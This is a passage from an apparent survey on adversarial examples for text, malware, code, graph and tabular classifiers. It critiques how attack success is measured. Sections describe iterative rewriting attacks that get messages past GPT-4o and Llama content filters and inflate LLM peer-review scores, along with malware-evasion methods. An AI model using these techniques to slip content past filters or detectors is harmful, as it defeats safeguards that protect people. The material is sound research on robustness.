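A second measure is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the old word and the new one. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as antonyms often do. If "good" is at (0.9, 0.3) and "bad" is at (0.8, 0.5), their similarity is 0.97, high enough to pass almost any threshold. TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

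Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well similarity in these adjusted embeddings separates true synonyms from other substitutes, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, so the adjustment works, but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense. In the review "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a fair substitute for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another sense. For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", the score was 0.43, worse than chance. A stricter threshold therefore tends to keep wrong word forms and reject real synonyms.

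Names and dates cause similar trouble because different names, or different dates, often appear in the same contexts in a corpus. Singh and colleagues found that attacks replaced Melbourne with other Australian cities, and that one attack changed the day of a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday.

A sentence encoder is a network that turns a passage into one list of numbers, so an attacker can compare two passages in the same way as two words. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items and found that antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. TextFooler requires about 0.88, but BERT-Attack never requires more than 0.7. BAE requires 0.936 but compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a series of small changes can add up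 to a large one.

Grammar checkers and language models test whether a sentence is well formed, so they can miss a change in meaning. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?", an example from Morris and colleagues, is as grammatical as Shakespeare's line about summer. Grammar checkers also miss grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool, a widely used checker, had found no mistakes, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per item.

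Language models measure fluency by perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ)),

where P(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of n words. If every word has a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. "The food was bad" is about as fluent as "the food was good", so a limit on perplexity does not prevent the swap.

### Resetting the thresholds by human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes made by two attacks preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They asked about meaning explicitly because people may call two sentences "similar" just for sharing most of their words. They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

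They then looked for thresholds at which people would generally agree that the altered text kept its meaning. For TextFooler, they raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5, the value in the version they tested, to 0.9, and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also added LanguageTool and ran the same search again on BERT classifiers. For the last two datasets in the table, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

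| Dataset | Meaning score: before / after | Attack success: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% / 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% / 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% / 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% / 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% / 14.8% |

The word threshold reduced the attack's success the most. On the short film reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

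The fall of 71 to 88 percentage points probably overstates how many of the original attacks were invalid, because word similarity separates good synonyms from bad ones so poorly that a threshold of 0.9 also rejects many good ones. Some of the attacks that survived are doubtful too. Chiang and Lee examined them and found that many just put a word into an ungrammatical form that LanguageTool had missed.

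Morris and colleagues also tested whether TextFooler outperformed the genetic attack because its limits were looser. With the same limits for both, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often on the short film reviews, at 95.0% against TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose thresholds and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. But it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

### How people read the altered texts

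Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, examined nine word-substitution attacks and found that none of the original papers had used more than six participants to evaluate them, and two had used none. They recruited 378 people and showed them reviews of up to 50 words, some unaltered and some changed to fool a classifier. Participants labelled each review positive or negative and judged whether a computer had altered it. They later saw altered reviews beside the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

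The table lists six of the nine attacks. PWWS takes its substitutes from the WordNet database, and CLARE, BAE and BERT-Attack take theirs from a network that predicts hidden words.

| Text | Labelled as in the dataset | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic search (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
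| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

People disagreed with the original label of 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

Results differed between attacks. With BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label barely more often than chance, yet they suspected these texts less often than most. Both attacks take substitutes from a network that predicts hidden words, so the new words are fluent but can reverse a review's meaning. In one example from Singh and colleagues, BAE replaced "powerful" with "short" in praise of a film. People found TextFooler's texts more suspicious but gave them the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered reviews, probably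 in large part because its counter-fitted embeddings keep antonyms out.

Altering more words made the texts look more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether people chose the original label. Limiting the number of changed words therefore does more to prevent clumsy text than to keep the label from changing. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across different amounts of alteration, so their averages may not match what an attack would typically produce.

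Some of the awkwardness comes from being limited to replacing single words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a sentiment classifier under the same limit, with no insertions or deletions. Other people rated the human-made and machine-made examples similarly for naturalness and grammar.

Whether a text looks suspicious matters little to someone distributing an illegal PDF, an example from Morris and colleagues, but a phishing email has to convince its reader. Awkward wording can also help defenders detect attacks. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing network trained to spot replaced words, hides the most suspicious words in a text, and compares the classifier's confidence before and after. A large change suggests an attack. The method needs only two queries and no examples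 of attacks, but it relies on individual words looking out of place.

### Substitutes that are not synonyms

Chiang and Lee also checked the substitutes for all 26,600 words replaced in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT network that sorts AG News items by topic. A program identified the sense of each original word, and they looked up the replacement in WordNet. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75% were synonyms in some other sense, as when PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a text about a scientist who analysed a politician's blood. Most of the rest were different forms of the same word.

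PWWS takes its candidate substitutes from a dictionary, while other methods use counter-fitted embeddings or BERT. Chiang and Lee collected the 30 best candidates from each of these other methods for every word that TextFooler had replaced. On average, 0.22 of the 30 candidates from counter-fitted embeddings were synonyms in the right sense. For BERT, the average was 0.08 or 0.14, depending on whether it was given the original word. More than 27 of the 30 had no listed relation to the original word.

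This strict test can reject acceptable substitutes, because WordNet does not list them all and the program may misjudge a word's sense. Nobody asked people to judge the unlisted candidates. Even a wrong synonym may not change the correct label, since a story about a politician's "lineage" is still world news. The audit shows that "synonym substitution" is a poor name for these attacks, but not how many of them changed the correct label.

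More fluent attacks can still change a text's meaning. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, criticized earlier attacks for this. Their own attack follows gradients while keeping perplexity low, and filters out antonyms listed in WordNet. Against BERT on short film reviews, it succeeded 93.5% of the time with an average perplexity of 266, compared with 82.8% and 431 for TextFooler. But Hou and colleagues reported that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning, according to *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025).

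### How far the success rates are inflated

An attack that fools a classifier on 90% of texts, but changes the correct label in a third of those cases, has a real success rate of 60%. Published success rates rarely exclude such cases, so they are too high, and the robust accuracies measured with the same attacks are too low.

The size of the correction depends on how much of the original meaning the altered text must keep. For a sentiment classifier, a negative review only has to remain negative, and by that standard TextFooler needs a small correction while BAE and CLARE need a large one. Morris and colleagues required the text to keep its whole meaning, which is the right standard when the attacker is a plagiarist or is spreading a particular false story. They concluded that, by this standard, BERT was fairly robust to the synonym attacks of the time, though their conclusion covers only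 the substitutions their search could find within its thresholds.

Invalid examples can also harm training, because the network learns to give the original label to a text it no longer fits. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to the training data, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Examples made under the strict thresholds did not lower accuracy, but neither set made the network noticeably more robust.

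### Misspellings

Changing letters is less likely to alter a text's meaning than replacing whole words, because people can usually recognize a misspelled word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose letter changes for this reason when they trained the text encoder of CLIP, a network that gives pictures and their captions similar embeddings.

Changing a single letter can still turn one word into another, so they adopted a rule from earlier work on image generators, which forbids any change that creates a new English word. The rule allows "cat" to become "cqt" but not "hat". It would still allow some changes that matter, such as "$10 million" becoming "$90 million".

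During training, the attack tries a space at 50 random positions in a caption, picks the position that moves the embedding furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. The network learns to give the altered caption the embedding that the original CLIP gave to the unaltered one. This training raised accuracy on AG News under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3%. The attacker in that test did not have to follow the rule about new words, so some of the remaining errors may be reasonable readings of a changed text.

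The rule mattered more in training. Training without it made the network more robust to altered text but lowered CLIP's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%, whereas the drop was small when the rule was applied. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat", so a network that has learned to treat "cat" and "hat" alike will confuse the classes. This is probably the textual counterpart of the excessive invariance that large L_∞ budgets caused on MNIST.

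### Language models as classifiers

Large language models can classify text from a plain instruction, without training on labelled examples (zero-shot classification). They can also rewrite whole messages, so an attacker isn't limited to swapping single words. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) still used the language model only to supply substitute words. Human judges and GPT-4 picked the most natural examples, and they chose the resulting text over that of TextFooler and BAE more than half the time.

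In *From Insight to Exploit* (November 2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues attacked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, that were acting as content filters. One model explains why the filter recognized a message, other models plan and write a new version, and another scores how similar the new version is to the original. The process repeats for up to eight rounds. The table gives the success rates when the same model served as both filter and attacker.

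| Messages | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Second spam dataset | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Fake news statements | 65.5% | 100% |

An earlier method, which had a language model add typos, synonyms or paraphrases without such guidance, never succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Such small changes hardly affected these models. The attacks that worked rewrote the text more freely, which makes it more important to check that the meaning stayed the same.

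For that check, a language model scored how similar each rewrite was to the original, and the minimum score was 7 with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama. Llama's scores were unreliable. In a simpler version of the attack, Sultana and colleagues found many rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message but still received high similarity scores. When GPT-4o wrote and checked the rewrites instead, the attack's success rate against Llama on the fake news statements fell from 100% to 60.9%. GPT-4o's stricter checking may explain part of the fall, but the model writing the rewrites had also changed.

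Even an accurate similarity score doesn't measure whether a rewrite has changed the correct label. If "crime has doubled" becomes "crime has risen", the statements are similar, but the second may be true even if the first is false. If an insult becomes a mild complaint, a filter that lets it through has made no mistake. The 96.8% for hateful speech would therefore mean more if people had relabelled the rewrites as hateful or harmless.

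A successful attack is harder to define for peer review, which has no single correct label. In June 2025, Lin, Chen and colleagues, in *Breaking the Reviewer*, asked four language models to score conference papers on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. Because searching the whole paper would take too long, they had the model review the unaltered paper and looked for passages that the review echoed. They applied five existing attacks to those passages, using misspellings, stray punctuation, substituted words or a change of style, and kept the version with the highest total score. They counted an attack as successful if the total rose by at least one point.

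Lin and colleagues conclude that simple changes to the text easily distort the models' assessments. However, one point spread over eight scores is a low threshold. If a model's scores vary from one run to the next, choosing the best of many versions will produce some increases by chance. Two of the five attacks were TextFooler and BERT-Attack, so the doubts about whether those attacks preserve meaning also apply here. In a scientific paper, replacing a technical term with a near-synonym can make a sentence false.

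The older approach has continued alongside these rewrites. The evolutionary attack that Singh and colleagues published in June 2026 cut a small convolutional network's accuracy on short film reviews from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. They measured meaning with a sentence encoder, and the average similarity to the original reviews was 0.83 for their attack and 0.85 for BAE. Such scores fall little even when antonyms replace the original words, so we can't tell from them how many of the reviews kept their label. Some of the changes were errors, such as "per" in place of "the", though a reader could still tell what the reviewer thought.

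Researchers have also used similar searches over text to test the safeguards of chat models.

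## 2016–2026: malware, program code and graphs

An attack on a text classifier produces text that the attacker can send as is. Many attacks on malware detectors produce only a feature vector, the list of facts about a program that the detector uses. The attacker still has to write a program that has those features and does the intended damage.

Suppose a detector counts the functions in a program and how many of them send data over the internet. Many programs have the vector (10, 1), so an attacker can't determine from the vector which one to write. No program has the vector (2, 5), because a program with two functions can't have five that send data.

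Researchers call the set of vectors a classifier can take as input the feature space, and the set of real objects the problem space. For images the two are nearly the same, because the pixel values are both the picture and the classifier's input. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF detectors worked in feature space, returning keyword counts instead of files. Graphs, such as social networks, pose a related problem, because any list of connections is a graph but may look nothing like a real network. People also can't easily tell whether an altered graph still means the same thing.

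### Adding features to Android apps

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) allowed only changes that are easy to make in a real app. They trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious Android apps. They represented each app as a vector of 545,333 zeros and ones, each recording whether the app has a certain feature, such as a permission it requests or a network address it contains. The average app has only 48 of these features.

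Their attack adapts the saliency-map method for images. At each step, it estimates which missing feature would most raise the network's score for "harmless", adds that feature and recomputes. Removing features could break the app, so the attacker may only add them. The additions must also be made in the manifest, a file that declares the app's components and permissions. A new declaration takes one line and does not interfere with the code.

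The attack stops after 20 additions, which is an L_0 limit. Grosse and colleagues call it an L_1 limit, but the two are equal when every change is from 0 to 1. An L_∞ limit would be useless because a single addition already reaches the maximum distance.

On MNIST, an L_0 budget was meant to keep the digit readable. People don't look at an app's feature vector, so for malware the budget limits the attacker's work and how unusual the app becomes. Grosse and colleagues chose a budget of 20 changes so that an app of average size would still have an ordinary number of features. The average malicious app has 62 features, and the middle half of malicious apps have between 35 and 83.

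The attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malicious apps that the networks had detected, depending on the network. It added 10 to 18 features on average.

Giving the detector fewer features mostly made it easier to fool. The attack fooled an ordinary network about 62% of the time, but up to 99% of the time when the network used only manifest features, all of which the attacker could add. Defensive distillation helped a little, and retraining on adversarial examples helped most networks.

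### What a real attack has to satisfy

A defender can undo some of these additions before classification, for example by deleting permissions that an app requests but never uses. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, raised this objection and set out four constraints that any attack on real objects should state in advance.

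| Constraint | Question it answers | For an image | For a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | What can the attacker change? | Each pixel, in whole steps from 0 to 255 | Often only additions of code |
| Preserved semantics | What has to stay the same? | The object shown | The program's behaviour |
| Plausibility | Would a person who inspects the result accept it as genuine? | The noise is hard to see | The code looks as if someone wrote it |
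| Robustness to preprocessing | Does the change survive routine processing? | Compression | Removal of redundant code |

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat a program's semantics as preserved if the modified version passes a chosen set of tests. They also used their scheme to compare ten earlier attacks and found that several, including one on images and one on text, did not explicitly account for preprocessing.

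A real change also tends to alter features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Let φ be the procedure that turns an object z into its vector x, and T the changes made to the object. The attacker wants the perturbation δ but gets

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η contains the side-effect features. New code may need a permission, a library or a renamed component before it works, and each of these can be a feature too.

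Suppose a detector adds up weights and flags any app that scores above 0. A malicious app scores 1.5, and the attacker wants to add a feature with weight −2.0, which should lower the score to −0.5. But the code that provides this feature also requires a permission (+0.4) and a library (+0.3), so the score is actually 0.2 and the detector still flags the app. If another app also scored 1.5 but already had the permission, the same code would lower its score to −0.2 and the detector would miss it. The side effects depend on the app, and an attacker usually can't calculate them all in advance.

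Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to the projection step in attacks on images, though no formula gives the nearest working program.

They also proved that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the vector fools the classifier. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change to the vector by changing the real object. Programs generally don't satisfy this condition, but images do because the attacker can set each pixel separately.

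A detector that withstands every vector in the permitted set also withstands every altered program, as long as the set includes all the vectors that altered programs can have. An L_p ball around the original program's vector may leave many of them out.

### An attack on whole apps

Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 real apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious, to test attacks on two detectors that examine an app without running it. They attacked DREBIN, a linear SVM, and Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both detectors and added code from harmless apps to malicious ones.

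The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the team's software managed to rebuild. The software rebuilt 90% of the apps when the attacker only had to cross the ordinary SVM's decision boundary, and 73% when the attacker had to get well past Sec-SVM's. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but the apps altered to evade it differed little in size and other statistics from those altered to evade the ordinary SVM, because one piece of real code can bring many features with it. The number of changed features therefore overstated the attacker's effort, which also weakens the case for Grosse and colleagues' limit of 20. Sec-SVM also caught only 69% of the unaltered malicious apps in the test set, compared with 90% for the ordinary SVM.

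The team checked that the altered apps installed and started, but could not test everything an app might do. They argued that the apps were plausible because the added code came from real apps, but did not ask analysts to inspect the altered ones.

### Does feature-space training protect against real programs?

Defenders would save a lot of time if they could train on vectors alone, because altering a vector takes a fraction of a second, while altering and testing a program can take a minute or more.

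Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of data in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The table gives robust accuracy against an attack designed to produce feasible examples. The botnet row is for a detector that looks for traffic from networks of hijacked computers.

| Task | No hardening | Trained on infeasible examples | Trained on feasible examples |
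|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
| Botnet traffic (one of three datasets) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Short film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |

Training malware classifiers on feature vectors altered by projected gradient descent gave almost no protection against real attacks, even with four times as many examples. Vectors that obeyed known rules of the file format did no better. The training examples covered the wrong part of the feature space, since the changes in real attacks pointed in a different direction from the artificial ones (cosine similarity 0.39) and were about 2,000 times larger relative to the distance to the nearest harmless program.

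For botnet traffic, the two attacks moved the vectors in similar directions and relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. Training against one attack therefore protected against the other.

Two details make the contrast less clear. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues made the gradient-based examples on a separate neural network, and some of the failure may come from poor transfer. For the reviews, they classed TextFooler's substitutions as realistic and misspellings as unrealistic, because a spelling and grammar checker caught 87% of the misspellings. But misspellings often preserve meaning better than TextFooler's substitutions.

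In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested transfer in both directions on a neural network that adapts to new Windows malware every month. Projected gradient descent on the features, with full access to the network, evaded the undefended detector every time. MalGuise, a black-box attack that alters the program file without changing what the program does, evaded it 13% of the time. Training on altered feature vectors cut the success rate of projected gradient descent to as little as 3.2%, and training on altered programs cut MalGuise's to 5.1%.

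Training on altered vectors did not consistently improve resistance to MalGuise, and the networks trained on altered programs remained fully vulnerable to projected gradient descent. The second result matters less for security, because many of the vectors that fool those networks may not correspond to any working program. But the 13% is not an upper limit on what real attackers can do, since MalGuise makes only one kind of change and uses only the detector's score.

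Defenders can still train on real altered programs. *REPLICANT* (August 2026) describes adversarial training as one of the few defences against evasion that have consistently worked in tests. Another approach is to design the detector around what attackers can do. If they can only add features to a program, they cannot evade a monotonic detector, whose malware score never falls when a feature is added.

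*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic detector on suitable features, and argues that experts should build robustness into the choice of features. However, monotonicity can make detection less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average.

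*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that Gmail's malware classification relied partly on a neural network that was vulnerable to transferred adversarial examples, and that a fairly simple defence made it considerably more robust.

### Renaming a variable

Programmers use neural networks that read source code, for example to find bugs or suggest function names. As in prose, every change to source code is visible. But the rules of a programming language determine exactly what a program does, so an attacker can make some changes that are certain to preserve its behaviour.

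The simplest way to change a program's code without changing what it does is to rename a variable. Suppose a function adds up a list of prices in a variable called "total" and returns the sum. If the programmer replaces "total" with "index" everywhere, the function still returns the same result for every list, because the computer uses the name only to tell one variable from another.

The new name must not already be in use. If "total" became "price", the two variables would merge, and the function would double the last price and return 6. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) therefore takes new names from other programs and excludes any that the target program already contains. In text, no comparable rule guarantees that replacing a word with a synonym preserves the meaning of the sentence.

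*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) chooses a variable's new name by following the gradient of the loss with respect to that variable, much as HotFlip did for words. One renaming can have a large effect because the variable may appear in many places. An attacker who does not want to rename anything can add an unused variable and choose its name in a similar way.

Other changes affect the structure of the code. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack by Quiring and colleagues on networks that identify a program's author by coding style. The attack uses a fixed set of changes that preserve the program's behaviour, such as turning one kind of loop into another. It leaves spaces and tabs unchanged, because a defender could standardize them before classification.

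A change that preserves a program's behaviour also preserves the correct label if the label depends only on behaviour, as when a network looks for a bug that makes the program crash. This is less clear when the network has to suggest a name for a function, because people also rely on variable names for that and a misleading one could confuse them too. Renaming can also make code look unnatural, so *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* gives priority to new names similar in meaning to the old ones.

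### Adding and removing edges

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and each paper's features record which words occur in its abstract. The classifier predicts the topic of each paper.

Graph convolutional networks combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, usually twice, so the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it. An attacker can therefore change the prediction for one node by altering others. A fraudster who has hijacked a few accounts might use them to make another account look honest.

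Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced an attack called Nettack. It replaces the network with a simpler linear one, whose class scores are

Â²XW.

X contains the features of all nodes, W contains the weights, and each multiplication by Â averages over neighbours once. The attack calculates how much each permitted change to an edge or a word would alter the target's scores, makes the most effective one, and repeats. This worked better than following a gradient, which sometimes pointed the wrong way because an edge is either present or absent.

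Nobody can inspect a graph with thousands of nodes by eye, so Zügner and colleagues replaced visual similarity with two statistical tests. The first concerns the nodes' degrees, meaning the number of edges that each one has. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree k is roughly proportional to k^(−α), so most nodes have few edges and a few have very many. Nettack calculates

Λ = 2[ℓ(old) + ℓ(new) − ℓ(both)],

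where ℓ measures how well a curve of this form fits a list of degrees. If one curve fits the old and new degrees together almost as well as separate curves do, Λ is close to zero. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below 0.004.

The second test allows a new word only if it often occurs with words already in the paper. With this test, Nettack added words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian" to papers on neural networks. Without it, the additions included "david", which occurred in none of the papers in that class.

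The total number of changes could not exceed the target's degree plus two. The table shows how many of the target nodes a graph convolutional network still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer (papers) | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, changing only five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |
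| Nettack, changing the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |

These attacks count as poisoning because the network was retrained on the altered graph in each case. Nettack was also very successful without retraining. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (May 2026) still includes Nettack among its test attacks.

### When new edges change the correct class

The degree test does not guarantee that a node keeps its meaning. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), Gosch, Sturm and colleagues point out that an attacker could rewire an entire graph without changing any node's degree, by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges. The customary budget is also large relative to the few edges most nodes have. A paper with three citations could lose all of them and gain two from another field.

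To measure how often this changes the correct class, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Any two nodes had a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not. The researchers knew these probabilities, so they could calculate the more likely class of any node before and after an attack.

An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes. If a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, its edges give odds of 4.2², or about 18 to 1, for A. After an attacker adds three edges to nodes in B, the odds are 4.2 to 1 for B. A budget of the node's degree plus two would allow six changes.

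The table shows the share of nodes whose more likely class changed when the attacker spent the whole budget on edges to the other class. Each node also has numerical features, and the columns differ in how often those features alone would identify the class.

| Edges the attacker may change | Features alone 68% accurate | Features alone 93% accurate | Features alone 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
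| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| The node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| The node's degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

When the features are weak, Nettack's usual budget is thus large enough to change the true class of nearly every node. A network that kept the same prediction for every change within the budget would often be wrong, like the MNIST networks that still classified a digit as a 3 after it had become a 5. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness and found it in every graph network they tested. In one setting, it accounted for 30% of the robustness that a standard test measured in a graph convolutional network. Combining the network with a method that spreads the known labels along the edges reduced this to 21%.

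The same budgets also allow true adversarial examples, which change the network's answer but not the more likely class. Under strong attacks, the networks ranked in the same order whether robustness was measured in the ordinary way or on these examples alone.

On real graphs, nobody knows the probabilities, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for similar behaviour. In a version of Cora, the network's answer for a typical paper with one citation stayed the same after more than ten changes, which suggests over-robustness but does not prove it.

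How serious this is depends on what "correct class" means. Gosch and colleagues use the class that the altered graph makes more likely. But false citations do not change a paper's topic, and having many honest friends does not make a fraudster honest. In such cases the original label remains true, though the altered graph may no longer contain enough evidence for any classifier to find it.

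## 2018–2026: tabular data

Banks, hospitals and security companies keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each fact about it. A classifier takes each row as a list of numbers, so an attacker can use gradients to alter it, much as with an image. But the altered row may describe a case that could not exist.

### One gradient step on a loan application

Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan to someone with an income of $40,000 and debts of $20,000. The network's other inputs are the ratio of debt to income, the number of accounts, and two 0/1 columns for housing, "rented" and "owned". Dollars and accounts have different scales, so the attacker first divides each numerical column by its typical spread, then takes a single L_∞ step of 0.4 in these units towards approval.

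| Column | Original | One unit | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $20,000 | $48,000 |
| Debt | $20,000 | $5,000 | $18,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accounts | 3 | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| Rented | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Owned | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The number of accounts must be whole, so 2.3 is invalid, and housing that is 0.6 rented and 0.4 owned fits neither category. The new debt divided by the new income is 0.375, which doesn't match the given ratio of 0.40. Rounding would give two accounts and a rented home, but that would remove the change in housing and might undo the attack.

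The row also has problems that rounding cannot fix. $8,000 of income counts the same as $2,000 of debt only because of the units the attacker chose. Closing an account may take one phone call, while earning another $8,000 may take years. If the table had a column for age, the step would have changed that too.

It is also unclear what counts as an imperceptible change in tabular data. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) ask whether it is imperceptible to change a payment from $200 to $201, or to change the device that sent it from an Android phone to an iPhone. Anyone who compares the old and new rows can see both changes.

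### Unimportant columns and learned embeddings

In 2019, Ballet and colleagues proposed LowProFool, an attack that hides its changes in columns to which a reviewer would pay little attention. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, give its objective as

minimize ‖v ⊙ δ‖_p² subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where v lists the importance of each column and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A change of 0.1 in a column with importance 0.8 therefore counts as much as a change of 0.8 in a column with importance 0.1. The attack takes a column's importance from the strength of its correlation with the label.

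Correlation does not perfectly predict what a reviewer notices, since a column can predict defaults well even if no one at the bank looks at it. The attack also handles only numerical columns and ignores any rules that connect them.

In 2020, Mathov and colleagues handled mixed column types by training a substitute model that converts each row into an embedding, much as text networks convert words. The attacker runs projected gradient descent on the embedding and converts the result back into a row. The method includes rules about data types and fixed columns, but Kireev and colleagues point out that it can't guarantee a feasible row.

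### What a change costs

Like the early work on spam, Kireev and colleagues used the attacker's expenses instead of a norm. The total cost, c(x, x′), is again the sum of the prices for the changed columns, which can be in dollars and can differ from one category to another. Unlike with a norm, raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The gain from a successful attack, g(x), is no longer fixed, so a fraudulent payment of $2,000 may be worth more than one of $200.

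Kireev and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker. One has the same budget for every row. The other attacks whenever the profit, g(x) − c(x, x′), which is the gain minus the cost of changing x to x′, reaches a chosen minimum, so it will spend more to get a large fraud past the classifier.

Their attack searches a graph of possible rows, an approach that Kulynych and colleagues had introduced in 2018. Two rows are neighbours if they differ in exactly one column, and continuous columns can take only values on a grid. From the current row, the attacker moves to the neighbour that raises the desired class's score most per dollar. Suppose a new email domain raises the score by 0.05 and costs $1, while a new payment card raises it by 0.20 and costs $10. The attacker changes the email domain first, because that raises the score by 0.05 per dollar, compared with 0.02 for the card. The search needs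 only the classifier's scores, so it works on any model that provides them.

A greedy search can miss the cheapest attack, so Kireev and colleagues compared it with a slower search that always finds the cheapest one on the grid. Against TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, the greedy attacks cost only 3% more on average. Across all the models tested, they cost 80% more on average, but the median greedy attack was as cheap as possible.

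One of their datasets contains about 600,000 payments, some of them fraudulent. The attacker could change the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. Nearly every attack on TabNet succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The profit figure depends on the team's own estimates of what each change would cost.

The simplest defence is to delete every column that the attacker can change. For a detector of Twitter bots, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so adversarial training could add almost nothing. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for the payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% for home loans, where guessing would give about 50%.

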